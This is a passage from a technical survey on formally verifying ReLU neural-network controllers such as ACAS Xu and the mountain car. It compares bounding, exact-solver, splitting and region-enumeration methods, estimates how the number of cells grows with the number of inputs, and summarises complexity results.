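| x₁ | x₂ | Range of s | Plain intervals | Symbolic intervals | Relaxation, α = ½ |
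|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 2 | 2 | **1.5** |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0.5 | **1.5** | **1.5** | |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 1 | 2 | 2 | |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 | **1.5** | **1.5** | |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 2 | **1** | |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.75 | 1.75 | | |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 1 | 1.75 | | |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | **1.5** | | |
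| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | **1.5** | | |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.5 to 1 | **1.5** | | |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | **1.5** | | |

Bold marks an upper bound low enough to accept the cell. The proof ends with six cells after eleven computations using plain intervals, three cells after five computations using symbolic intervals, and one cell using the relaxation.

ReluVal's successor, Neurify, sets $\alpha$ to $u/(u - l)$, which is ½ on the full square. Newer tools search for good slopes. α,β-CROWN does this by gradient ascent (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In a network with 300 units, each undecided unit has its own slope, so the search takes extra time on each cell and saves time overall only if it avoids enough cuts.

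**Exact solvers** lose nothing. One way to build one is to give each undecided unit a variable $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1, and to describe its output $z$ by

$$z \ge 0, \quad z \ge s, \quad z \le u\,\delta, \quad z \le s - l\,(1 - \delta).$$

Setting $\delta = 1$ forces $z = s$, and $\delta = 0$ forces $z = 0$. With these constraints, the query becomes a mixed-integer linear program, for which mature commercial solvers exist. The example has one undecided unit, which gives two cases, $y = 1$ and $y = 1 + s$ with $s \le 0$. The solver therefore finds a maximum of 1.

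Katz and colleagues built Reluplex on the simplex method, which solves systems of linear equations and inequalities by adjusting a few variables at a time. Each unit has one variable for its sum and another for its output, and at first the output may not equal the ReLU of the sum. Reluplex corrects these mismatches one by one, and if a unit keeps needing correction, it treats the active and inactive cases separately. Marabou is a faster successor. The general verification problem is NP-complete, so any exact method may need time that grows exponentially with the number of undecided units.

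### Three methods on 341,523 cells

On small cells, exact answers may not be worth the extra computation. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, compared three methods on the mountain car, a standard control problem. A car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight out, so it has to rock back and forth to gain speed. The controller takes the car's position and velocity and scores three actions: accelerate left, accelerate right or do neither. It has five hidden layers of 30 units each.

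Julian and Kochenderfer divided the input domain into 341,523 rectangular cells and asked which actions the network could choose in each. This takes three queries per cell, each to check whether a particular action gets the best score at any point in the cell. The alternative to the two verifiers was to evaluate 100 random points in each cell.

| Method | Time on one CPU | Possible actions, added over all cells | Errors |
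|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 172.9 s | 344,126 | one action missed |
| ReluVal | 73.0 s | 344,127 | none |
| Reluplex | 57,360 s | 344,130 | three spurious actions |

Sampling evaluated the network 34 million times, took more than twice as long as the proof, and still missed an action. The three spurious actions arose because Reluplex's numerical tolerance let it accept points just outside a cell. They disappeared when Julian and Kochenderfer tightened the tolerance. A spurious action makes the analysis more cautious than necessary, whereas a missed one could let an unsafe controller pass.

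Reluplex took about a sixth of a second per cell, almost 800 times as long as ReluVal, which took about a fifth of a millisecond. The totals exceed the number of cells by only about 2,600, so the network can choose just one action in more than 99% of the cells. Simple bounds probably settle most of these cells immediately, leaving little for an exact solver to add, which may explain the difference in speed. Julian and Kochenderfer also point out that many verifiers run faster on narrower input ranges, so checking many small cells doesn't necessarily take longer than checking a few large ones.

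### Choosing the cells and the cuts

The simplest cover is a uniform grid. It is easy to store, to divide among processors and to check for gaps, but a cell size small enough for the hardest part of the domain is wasteful everywhere else. Someone also has to find a suitable size. For property φ₉ of ACAS Xu, the verifier ERAN came with a preset division into 6,300 regions. Bak and colleagues timed ERAN at 318 seconds on this property, but objected that this did not include the time someone had spent finding the number of regions to use.

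A graded grid has smaller cells in places known to be difficult. The mountain-car grid is uniform over most of the domain and much finer in a few areas, such as where the car is nearly stationary or where full power only just overcomes gravity. Julian and Kochenderfer produced it by repeatedly dividing any cell that, by their bounds, the car might not leave in one time step, so the cell sizes depended on the car's motion and very little on the network. Adaptive splitting, as in the loop above, divides the cells where the proof fails. It usually needs the fewest cells for a given property, but the cells generally change if the property changes or the network is retrained.

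Adaptive splitting also needs a rule for choosing which input to cut. The obvious rule is to halve the widest side, which depends on the units. In ACAS Xu, with distance in feet and angles in radians, the distance range is so much wider than the angle ranges that this rule would halve the distance fourteen times before cutting an angle. Measuring the sides in the network's own rescaled inputs avoids this problem.

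Even then, the widest input may have little influence on the output, and cutting it doubles the work for almost no gain. If a relaxation gives the bound

$$y \le c_0 + c_1 x_1 + \dots + c_n x_n,$$

then input $i$ contributes $|c_i|$ times its width to the variation of the bound across the cell, and the verifier can cut the input with the largest contribution. ReluVal makes a similar choice using the network's gradients. These scores are estimates, since a cut also changes which units are undecided, and the effect of that is hard to predict without trying it.

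### Splitting on inputs or on neurons

Instead of cutting a side of the box, a verifier can split on a neuron. It picks an undecided ReLU unit and considers separately the inputs that make it active and those that make it inactive, which removes one source of error from each part. This process must end because there are finitely many units, whereas halving the inputs can go on forever. But input cuts have advantages for the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 units and only five inputs. Each cut tightens the bounds on many units at once, and both parts are still boxes.

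The order of neuron splits can make a large difference. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, illustrate this with the network

$$f(x_1, x_2) = -\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$

where $x_1$ lies between −1 and 1 and $x_2$ between 0 and 1. The query asks whether $f$ can be −0.5 or less. If the verifier first makes the first unit inactive, then $x_1$ is at most 0, so $x_1 - x_2$ is also at most 0 and the second unit is inactive too. The output is zero, and half of the problem is finished. Starting with the second unit is less effective. Making it active does settle the first unit, because $x_1$ is then at least $x_2$ and so cannot be negative, but making it inactive leaves the first unit undecided, and the verifier has to split again.

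Existing rules for choosing which unit to split rely on quick estimates. Polarity ranks units by how balanced their ranges are around zero, BaBSR estimates how much each split would tighten the output bounds, and Pseudo-Impact uses a record of how much earlier splits on a unit helped. Swisa and Katz instead used reinforcement learning inside Marabou to train a policy to choose. The policy receives the bounds on each undecided unit, the scores from existing rules, and some information about the search so far. For every split, it receives a penalty equal to the number of further splits needed to finish that part of the search, divided by the largest number possible. It first learned to imitate the existing rules and then learned from its own choices, with about two hours of training in total.

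They trained it on about 5% of the queries for φ₁ to φ₄ on all 45 networks and tested it on the rest. Each query had one hour on a single CPU, and every method used Pseudo-Impact for the first three splits.

| Splitting rule | Solved | Timed out | Average time | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 147 | 23 | 693 s | 838,987 |
| BaBSR | 145 | 25 | 776 s | 779,218 |
| Polarity | 143 | 27 | 771 s | 795,487 |
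| Pseudo-Impact | 107 | 63 | 1,347 s | 1,183,587 |

The averages count each timeout as a full hour. Without the timeouts, the learned policy and Polarity both average just under four minutes per solved query, so the apparent 10% improvement comes from four fewer timeouts. On a second set of 2,970 queries, testing whether the advisory stays the same near a given input, the learned policy solved 2,848 and Polarity 2,826. These gains are modest, and changing the solver can bring much larger ones. Bak and colleagues had already settled all 180 queries for φ₁ to φ₄ in 2020, each in under ten minutes on a six-core laptop, or at most about one core-hour per query.

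Neither kind of split is ideal for properties that compare two inputs, such as requiring similar inputs to give similar scores. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, run two copies of the network and bound the difference between each unit's two values. They then split on whether that difference is positive or negative. On 817 problems, some of them from ACAS Xu, this solved more problems in less time than splitting on individual units. But knowing the sign of the difference does not make either copy of the unit linear, so the method is still incomplete.

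### Cutting along a unit's own boundary

An input cut parallel to a side of the box cannot force a particular unit to be active or inactive. In *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, Hjort and Rezine (2026) use the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x) to show how much trouble this can cause. The network computes the larger of x and y when both lie between 0 and 1, and the task is to prove that its output is at most 1.

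The second unit switches on the diagonal y = x, which runs into the corner (1, 1). However often the verifier halves the sides, some cell contains that corner. If its sides have lengths $p$ and $q$, the relaxation gives an upper bound of

$$1 + \frac{pq}{p + q},$$

which approaches 1 but never reaches it. A better slope does not help, because the error comes from the upper line, which has no adjustable slope. The example is extreme in that the property has no margin at all. If the required bound were 1.01, halving would eventually succeed.

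A single cut along the diagonal is enough, since the output is y on one side and x on the other. But the two parts are triangles, and fast bounding methods need boxes. Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, therefore switches to new coordinates, one of which runs perpendicular to the cut. It finds the range of each new coordinate over the part by linear programming, then computes bounds over the resulting tilted box. In the example, this first pass still gives a bound of 1.5, because the tilted box is larger than the triangle, but it shows that the second unit is active. DCut then uses that fact to repeat the computation in the original coordinates, and the bound drops to 1.

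In deeper layers, DCut uses linear lower and upper bounds on a unit's sum, because the sum itself is not a linear function of the inputs. It divides the cell into a part where the lower bound is positive and the unit must be active, a part where the upper bound is negative and the unit must be inactive, and a strip in between where the bounds don't determine whether the unit is active. The linear programs are small because they involve only the network's inputs.

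Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal on the ACAS Xu properties. DCut needed fewer subproblems in 93.5% of the cases, sometimes by a factor of a hundred or more. It finished with 17,532 proved pieces against ReluVal's 621,592 in one case of φ₁, and with 64 against 33,000 in one case of φ₃. Yet DCut was faster in only 11.6% of the cases, because its linear programs take much longer to run than ReluVal's arithmetic. About nine in ten runs finished within ten seconds. DCut's pieces are also no longer boxes, which makes the finished cover harder to store and check. For most low-dimensional covers, plain cuts with good bounds therefore look like the better starting point, with informed cuts reserved for cells where plain ones make little progress.

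### Following the network's own linear regions

If a verifier splits on every undecided unit, the resulting cells are the network's linear regions, the parts of the input domain on which the network computes a single linear function. Any decision boundary within a region is flat, so a linear program can check the property exactly there, and only rounding can leave a cell unresolved.

A verifier can find the regions where the network is affine by pushing the input box through the network layer by layer. Whenever a unit can have either sign on the current set, the verifier cuts the set in two along the surface where the sign changes. Bak and colleagues did this in nnenum, which stores each piece as a polytope in the input space together with an affine map to the current layer, so every piece stays five-dimensional for ACAS Xu however wide the layers are. Testing the sign of a unit exactly requires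 a linear program, so nnenum first settles many of the tests with a quick over-approximation. Such savings helped nnenum finish φ₉ in 88 seconds, while an older tool called NNV took three and a half hours to explore the same 338,600 regions.

Bak and colleagues measured these times in 2020 for the properties that apply to a single network. They checked φ₆ in two parts. A dash means the tool produced no answer.

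| Property | Result | nnenum | Neurify | NNV | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ₅ | holds | 13 s | 12 s | 671 s | 1,969 s |
| φ₆, first part | holds | 67 s | 3 s | 6,230 s | 12,425 s |
| φ₆, second part | holds | 76 s | 1 s | 7,612 s | 17,755 s |
| φ₇ | fails | 5,948 s | 804 s | – | – |
| φ₈ | fails | 0.7 s | 64 s | – | – |
| φ₉ | holds | 88 s | 393 s | 12,576 s | 15,235 s |
| φ₁₀ | holds | 12 s | 1 s | 457 s | 2,795 s |

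Property φ₇, the only one that spans a whole domain, is false. Reluplex timed out on it in 2017, and nnenum went through hundreds of millions of regions before it found a violation.

No single method is best in every case. Neurify, which bounds and splits, is much faster than enumeration when the outputs stay far from violating the property, because rough bounds on large cells are then enough. Enumeration has to visit every region, however safe it is. The network fixes the number of regions, which can be large even in a small box. The box for φ₉ occupies about one part in 32 million of the domain and still contains those 338,600 regions. Enumeration is therefore suited to small boxes where the property is nearly violated, and poorly suited to covering an entire domain.

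The regions can also be found by starting from one and moving to its neighbours, as Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021) do in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*. A region is the set of points that satisfy one linear inequality per unit. Whether the unit is active determines the direction of its inequality. To look for a neighbour, the algorithm reverses one inequality and uses a linear program to test whether any point satisfies the new set. If one does, the algorithm adds the region across that boundary to a queue, unless it has already visited that region. When the queue is empty, the algorithm has visited every region in the box.

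In a network with several layers, reversing an inequality in an early layer changes the coefficients of the inequalities in all later layers. Xu and colleagues therefore find the regions of the first layer first, and then the subdivisions within each. In a two-dimensional example, one hidden layer of 20 units divided the input square into 91 regions, although 20 units have over a million possible on-off patterns. A network with layers of 10 and 5 units had 41 regions.

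A search that starts from the inside can begin at a point of interest and stop at any time, with each visited region fully checked. Pushing the whole box through the network yields regions only once a piece has passed through all the layers. Some earlier methods also moved from region to region, but they found the next one by random sampling. They could miss regions, so their results are not guaranteed to cover the box.

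### Reusing work from a larger cell

When a solver runs out of time on a cell, the simplest response is to split the cell and start again on both halves. This discards everything the solver has learned, though much of it still holds in the halves. For example, if the solver has shown that no input in the cell makes unit A inactive and unit B active at the same time, then no input in either half can do so, because each half is part of the original cell.

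Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) added this idea to Marabou in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*. Their version records every impossible combination of unit states, called a conflict, and passes it on to the smaller cells. A SAT solver, a program for problems in true-or-false logic, compares the current combination with the stored conflicts. It can rule the combination out immediately, or deduce the state of a unit that the verifier would otherwise have to split on. In the example above, once unit A is inactive, the solver can deduce that unit B must be inactive too.

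The test used a network that certifies the safety of a spacecraft docking controller with four state variables. Marabou had 5 seconds for the first attempt at each query. If it failed, it halved the widest input and allowed 1.5 times as long for the next level, up to a total of 1,200 seconds. Of the 680 queries, 491 needed at least one split. Reusing conflicts reduced the average time on these from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, and the number of unsolved queries from two to none. Elsaleh and colleagues did not try input splitting on ACAS Xu, so the 1.9-fold speedup may not carry over to it. The benefit also depends on the solver working for a long time on cells that it then has to split. A method like ReluVal's, which stops work on a cell after a fraction of a millisecond, has no conflicts to pass on, although it could still record which units were already settled in a larger cell.

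### Current verifiers on ACAS Xu

The yearly verification competition still includes the ACAS Xu networks, with 186 queries: φ₁ to φ₄ on all 45 networks, and φ₅ to φ₁₀ on one network each. In 2025, each query had a limit of 116 seconds, which fits the whole set into six hours. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the same queries and total time. In 2020, the faster of the two tools that solved φ₇ took 804 seconds. Since 2025 the competition has given no bonus for speed, so the rankings show only which tools answer the most queries within the limit.

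Those rankings also combine ACAS Xu with many larger networks. α,β-CROWN came first overall in both years. In 2026, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second, and PyRAT came third. Kaulen and colleagues observed in 2025 that the strongest tools have largely settled on the same design, which combines linear relaxation on graphics processors with splitting. These tools often split the inputs when a network has few of them. PyRAT splits on inputs in small networks and on neurons in larger ones, CORA splits on inputs and neurons at once, and MathWorks sets α,β-CROWN to input splitting in its ACAS Xu example.

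Start-up time matters more when verifying a cover than in a competition, because a cover may consist of hundreds of thousands of easy queries, whereas a competition query is a single hard problem. Kaulen and colleagues measured start-up times from 0.9 seconds for nnenum to 14.2 seconds for NNV, and α,β-CROWN took 6.0 seconds. Starting α,β-CROWN separately for each of the 341,523 mountain-car cells would take 24 days on start-up alone. Anyone building a cover should therefore load the network once and send the cells through in batches, which suits graphics processors well.

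The organisers have also had to handle the kind of numerical error that produced Reluplex's spurious actions. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must satisfy the input limits exactly. If its outputs fall short of a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against another tool that proved the property. Requiring exact input limits is sensible for a cover too, because a reported violation slightly outside its cell is no evidence about that cell, though it may be a real violation in the cell next to it.

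## How the number of cells grows with the number of inputs

An engineer can estimate the size of a cover before running a verifier on all of it. To do this, the engineer needs the range of each input, the width of a cell in each direction, and the time a typical cell takes to verify.

### Counting the cells of a grid

If input $i$ has a range of length $R_i$ and the cells have width $w_i$ in that direction, a uniform grid over $n$ inputs has

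$$N = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left\lceil \frac{R_i}{w_i} \right\rceil$$

cells, where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose, for example, that someone wants to cover the domain of one ACAS Xu network with cells the size of the box in property φ₃. That box is 300 ft long in distance, 0.12 radians wide in the angle to the intruder, about 0.042 radians wide in heading, and a fifth of the range in each speed. The grid has 203 × 53 × 152 × 5 × 5 cells, or about 41 million, and the 45 networks together need 1.84 billion.

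Verifying that many cells would take one processor 21 days at a millisecond per cell, or 58 years at a second per cell. The time per cell therefore matters as much as the count, and is worth measuring first on a random sample.

If the cells are too coarse, their widths can be halved. Halving the width along one input doubles the number of cells, and halving it along all $n$ inputs multiplies the number by $2^n$, which is 4 for two inputs and 32 for five. Refining a grid that was only slightly too coarse can therefore easily produce too many cells to verify.

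### Cells along a decision surface

Most of those small cells are unnecessary when the network gives the same advisory over large areas. The regions of two different advisories meet along a surface with one dimension fewer than the domain, such as a curve in a two-dimensional domain. If the grid has $k$ cells along each of the $n$ dimensions, a flat surface parallel to a face of the domain passes through $k^{n-1}$ cells. A tilted or folded surface passes through more, say $c\,k^{n-1}$ for some constant $c$.

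Halving the cell widths doubles $k$, and the surface then passes through $2^{n-1}$ times as many cells. Each cell has $1/2^n$ of the old volume, so the total volume of the cells the surface passes through halves. With 100 cells per side, a flat surface leaves 1% of the domain in undecided cells, whatever the number of inputs.

Adaptive splitting also produces larger cells away from the surface, but these add little to the total. Each crossed cell splits into $2^n$ parts, and on average half of them are crossed again. If its bounds are tight enough, the verifier can accept the other half, so each round adds about as many accepted cells as crossed ones. The last round adds the most cells. The finished cover has two to three times as many cells as the surface crosses at the smallest size.

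The table compares the two laws at 100 cells per side, with $c = 1$. The times are based on 0.2 milliseconds per cell, roughly the time ReluVal took on the mountain car.

| Inputs | Whole grid | Time | Cells along one surface | Time | Growth per halving: grid | Growth per halving: surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 2 s | 100 | 0.02 s | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 million | 3 min | 10,000 | 2 s | 8 | 4 |
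| 5 | 10 billion | 23 days | 100 million | 6 hours | 32 | 16 |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 630 million years | 10¹⁸ | 6 million years | 1,024 | 512 |

Following the surface reduces the number of cells about as much as removing one input would. This helps a great deal with five inputs, but with ten there are still far too many cells.

The mountain car gives a rough check on the surface law. If its 341,523 cells formed a uniform square grid, each side would have about 584 cells. At most 2,604 of the cells allow more than one action, which is about 4.5 × 584. This is the number to expect if the total length of the decision curves is four or five times the side of the domain. The real grid is uneven, so the agreement is only weak evidence for the law.

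Sydney Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, measured how much time this kind of splitting saves. They used VerticalCAS networks with four inputs, the fourth being the intruder's vertical rate. Their version of the prove-or-split loop splits a cell whenever ReluVal finds more than one possible advisory in it, until the cells reach a minimum size. Each part inherits the cell's list of possible advisories, so ReluVal doesn't have to retest the ones it has already ruled out.

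A refined version first runs the network at the corners of the cell. If two corners get different advisories, the program splits the cell without calling ReluVal, cutting only along directions in which neighbouring corners differ. If all the corners get the same advisory, ReluVal still has to check the interior.

| Splitting method | Intruder's vertical rate fixed | All four inputs |
|---|---|---|
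| Uniform grid at the minimum size | 235.5 s | about 16,000 s (estimated) |
| Split in every direction | 21.9 s | 2,500.3 s |
| Split according to the corners | 5.5 s | 655.6 s |

The last method was 43 times as fast as the uniform grid on the smaller problem and about 24 times as fast on the full one. The number of inputs also limits this method, because a cell has $2^n$ corners when there are $n$ inputs, which means 16 corners with four inputs and over a million with twenty. In the worst case, every cell contains a decision boundary and the program ends up with the full uniform grid.

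An engineer can also use the two laws during an adaptive run by counting the undecided cells each time all the widths have halved. If the count grows by a factor of about $2^{n-1}$, the undecided cells lie along a surface, and the counts for the next few rounds are easy to predict. If it grows by a factor of nearly $2^n$, almost no cells are passing, which suggests that the cells are still too large for the bounds or that the property is false over a whole region.

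### Counts from published studies

The main studies of small controllers report counts from a few hundred thousand to tens of millions.

| System | Study | Variables divided into cells | Held fixed | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | Julian and Kochenderfer | position, velocity | nothing | 341,523 cells |
| VerticalCAS | Julian and Kochenderfer | relative height, ownship's vertical rate, τ | intruder in level flight | 653,600 cells |
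| HorizontalCAS | Julian and Kochenderfer | intruder's position (two coordinates) and heading | speeds of 200 and 185 ft/s | 74.1 million cells |
| ACAS Xu, forwards from first detection | Clavière and colleagues | intruder's place on a circle, its heading | speeds of 700 and 600 ft/s, equal altitude | 198,764 starting cells |
| ACAS Xu, backwards from a collision | Bak and Tran | ownship's position and heading, both speeds, previous advisory, whether τ is falling | intruder's position and heading at the collision | 1,267,200 starting pieces |

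These numbers measure different things. The first three rows count cells in a network's input domain. VerticalCAS has 380 intervals of height, 43 of vertical rate and 40 of τ, which gives 653,600 cells. Checking each cell for nine advisories on nine networks took 52.5 million queries and 5.54 CPU-hours. The cells cover only heights within 3,000 ft and vertical rates within 2,500 ft/min, about 16% of the table's domain in those two variables.

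HorizontalCAS has five advisories and 40 networks, so its 74.1 million cells required 14.8 billion queries, which took 227 CPU-hours. Even at one bit each, the answers would fill 1.85 GB, more than 45 times the size of the lookup table that the networks replace. A query took 0.06 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.38 for VerticalCAS, although the networks have the same hidden layers. An engineer therefore cannot assume that the time per query will be the same for two systems, even when they are this similar.

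Clavière and colleagues divided only the states in which an encounter can begin. They placed the intruder on a circle 8,000 ft from the ownship, cut the circle into 629 arcs of 80 ft, and cut the inward headings into 316 intervals. They then ran a separate computation over time from each starting cell. If the computation failed, they halved the cell in both position coordinates and in heading, producing eight new cells, and they repeated this up to twice. One starting cell could therefore become 64, and the whole set could become 12.7 million. The analysis took about 12 days. Halving the arc and the heading directly would have produced four cells instead of eight, because the starting states form a two-dimensional set.

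Bak and Tran divided up the collisions themselves. With a position width of 500 ft, a speed width of 100 ft/s and a heading width of 1.5 degrees, the count is

$$4 \times 11 \times 12 \times 240 \times 5 \times 2 = 1{,}267{,}200.$$

The factors in this count are four squares of position, the intervals for the two speeds, the ownship's headings, the five previous advisories, and whether τ is zero throughout or counting down. The count is small for a problem in which both speeds vary because a disc of radius 500 ft covers only about 1/15,000 of the area within the system's range. At the two HorizontalCAS speeds, with positions divided twice as finely, their method started from only 38,400 pieces and finished in 60.6 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors. However, each piece can lead to many earlier states that also need checking, and the proof applies to a controller that rounds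 its inputs first.

### Adding two speeds to HorizontalCAS

No one has reported a grid like the HorizontalCAS one with both speeds free, but its size is easy to estimate. What follows is arithmetic and not a measured result. With ten intervals for each speed, the count becomes

$$74.1 \text{ million} \times 10 \times 10 = 7.4 \text{ billion cells}.$$

If the computing time grows in proportion, the 227 CPU-hours become 22,700. That is two and a half years on one processor, or about a day on a thousand, which would probably be feasible for a certification project.

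Ten intervals may be too few, though. Over the speed ranges of ACAS Xu, the intervals would be 110 and 120 ft/s wide, so uncertainty in the intruder's speed alone would make its position uncertain by up to 120 ft after one second. Intervals of 10 ft/s would give 110 × 120 = 13,200 combinations of speed intervals, requiring 978 billion cells and about 3 million CPU-hours.

Scaling in proportion is also an optimistic assumption, because wide cells take longer to check. When Julian and Kochenderfer enlarged the HorizontalCAS cells to allow for position errors of up to 5% of the distance, ReluVal took about a hundred times as long. Networks with five inputs might also need to be larger. But adaptive splitting could save much of the work, so the estimate mainly helps to decide whether a plain grid is worth trying.

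### What complexity theory says

A better algorithm probably can't avoid this growth in general, because finding a violation is NP-complete, as Guy Katz and his co-authors proved in the Reluplex paper. Deciding whether a property always holds is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, according to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024). But Ferlez and Shoukry point out in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2021) that the Reluplex proof turns each variable of a logical formula into a separate network input. Longer formulas need more inputs, so the proof doesn't show how hard verification is when a network has five inputs and only the number of units grows.

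For one hidden layer the answer is encouraging. Each unit switches between active and inactive along a flat surface in the input space, and $m$ such surfaces divide an $n$-dimensional space into at most

$$\sum_{j=0}^{n} \binom{m}{j}$$

regions. With 50 units and five inputs this is 2,369,936, far fewer than the 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) conceivable patterns of active and inactive units. These are the network's linear regions, each of which a linear program can check. For a fixed number of inputs, the number of regions grows only like $m^n$, which is a polynomial in $m$. Ferlez and Shoukry used this to prove that verification takes polynomial time in the number of units for such networks, and for a special deeper design called a two-level lattice. The time still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

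In an ordinary deep network, every further layer can divide each region again. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that listing all the regions and checking each one takes time

$$m^{Ln} \times \text{(a polynomial in the size of the problem)}$$

for $L$ hidden layers of at most $m$ units. For an ACAS Xu network, $m^{Ln}$ is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. This is an upper limit and useless as a forecast: nnenum found 338,600 regions in the box of property φ₉.

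Froese and colleagues show that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no method can keep the number of inputs out of the exponent of $m$, as a running time that grows like $2^n m^2$ would. The hypothesis is a widely used conjecture that deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied takes exponential time in the worst case.

Their proof converts a graph problem into a network. The problem is to decide whether a graph whose nodes have $k$ colours contains $k$ nodes, one of each colour, that are all joined to one another. The network has one hidden layer and $k$ inputs, each of which selects a node of one colour. The output increases by 1 for each input that matches a node and by 1 for each selected pair that is joined. Each node is represented by a number, chosen so that the sum of two of these numbers identifies the pair, which lets a few units that receive only the sum recognise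 an edge. The output can reach $k + k(k-1)/2$ only if the graph contains the required set of nodes, and otherwise stays at least 1 lower. A fast way to prove bounds on such networks would therefore solve the graph problem quickly, but the conjecture rules out any method for that problem whose running time has an exponent that does not grow with $k$.

Froese and colleagues prove that verification is NP-hard even with a single input if the network can have any number of layers. In their construction, successive layers extract the digits of the input, and the rest of the network uses them as separate inputs.

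These theorems are about the worst possible networks. Sydney Katz and colleagues note that a trained controller usually gives the same advice over large areas of its input domain. Adaptive splitting therefore works much better in practice than the worst case suggests.

### Ways to need fewer cells

Tighter bounds reduce the count by letting larger cells pass. The other savings come from the problem itself.

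Symmetry reduces the number of inputs. Describing two aircraft in a plane takes eight numbers, since each aircraft has two coordinates, a heading and a speed. Moving or turning the whole encounter doesn't affect the controller, so three of these numbers are redundant, which leaves the five inputs of ACAS Xu. At 100 cells per variable, removing three variables divides the number of cells by a million. Bak and Tran used the same symmetry when they placed the intruder at the origin, flying due east, at the moment of collision.

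Left-right symmetry is harder to exploit. An encounter from the left is the mirror image of one from the right, and the results of Clavière and colleagues were roughly symmetrical. A proof cannot rely on rough symmetry, because training may have left the network with a fault on one side only. A designer could make the symmetry exact, and so need only half of the cover, by reflecting every right-hand encounter, including the previous advisory, before it reaches the network and then reflecting the advice back.

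Fixing a variable at one value, as HorizontalCAS does with both speeds, reduces the number of cells by removing a whole dimension, but proofs at 200 ft/s and 210 ft/s do not cover 205 ft/s. Narrowing a variable's range eliminates fewer cells, but the result still covers a range of conditions. Bak and Tran halved their cell widths for position and speed, four variables in all, which would have raised the count 16-fold to 20.3 million. They kept it to 3.7 million by also restricting the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s.

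Cells can be larger where decisions matter less. Julian and Kochenderfer made the VerticalCAS cells small near the ownship's altitude and larger further away. For HorizontalCAS, they tested how late the system could start reacting. They proved that it still avoided collisions when intruders first appeared at the edge of a circle with a radius of 6,800 ft, centred 4,800 ft ahead of the ownship, but they could not prove this for a radius of 6,000 ft and a centre 4,000 ft ahead. The larger circle covers less than 2% of the area within the system's 50,000 ft range. Much larger cells might therefore be enough for distant intruders, though they did not test such a grid.

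In many states no single decision can cause a collision, so only the other, critical states need checking. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* (Genin, Papusha and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to a simplified game. Two aircraft fly towards each other at equal, constant horizontal speed, and at each step both choose a vertical acceleration. One aircraft, the intruder, tries to hit the other, the ownship, which can accelerate slightly harder.

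A state is safeable if the ownship can still escape at the next step whatever it does now. A state is critical if the ownship can still escape at the next step, but only by choosing a suitable action now, and unsafe if no action now guarantees an escape. If the network acts correctly in every critical state, an encounter that begins in a safeable or critical state never becomes unsafe. The induction is the same as for the safe regions described earlier, except that every action is allowed in a safeable state. *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* (Genin) describes the resulting guarantee as covering a large part of the state space.

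Genin and colleagues divided the space of relative altitude, relative vertical speed and time to horizontal conflict into 23.2 million cubes. Only 185,000 of them, or 0.8%, contained critical states. They used Z3, a general-purpose solver, to check the network, with its two hidden layers of 16 units, on those cubes. Z3 proved 21,400 safe, and over 90% of the others contained a real counterexample. The controller was therefore poor, but showing this took less than 1% of the checks needed to cover every cube. Only 9.9% of random encounters entered a critical cube, so simulation would mostly have tested states where no failure was possible.

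The saving shrinks as the cubes get smaller. Critical states form a band whose thickness depends on how far the aircraft can move in one time step. Once the cubes are much smaller than the thickness of this band, halving their side length multiplies the number of critical cubes by eight, as in a full grid, rather than four.

The same laboratory had previously worked on a verified fallback controller that takes over in critical states. In *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021) explain that two controllers can interfere with each other and keep the vehicle from making progress, so the team looked for guarantees about the network itself.

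### Why a grid cannot cover images

None of these reductions makes the method practical for image inputs. A 16 by 16 pixel greyscale image has 256 inputs. Halving each input's range once gives 2²⁵⁶ cells, or about 10⁷⁷, and following a single decision surface only reduces this to 2²⁵⁵. Even then, the cells would be useless because each would still allow every pixel to vary over half its brightness range.

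Almost all of those cells contain only noise, and Froese and colleagues mention the common assumption that real data lie near a set of much lower dimension. To cover only that set, an engineer would have to describe it exactly and prove that every picture the camera can take belongs to it. For a controller that receives distances, angles and speeds, the engineer can define the domain with just a lower and an upper limit for each input.

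## Rounding the inputs so that each cell needs one evaluation

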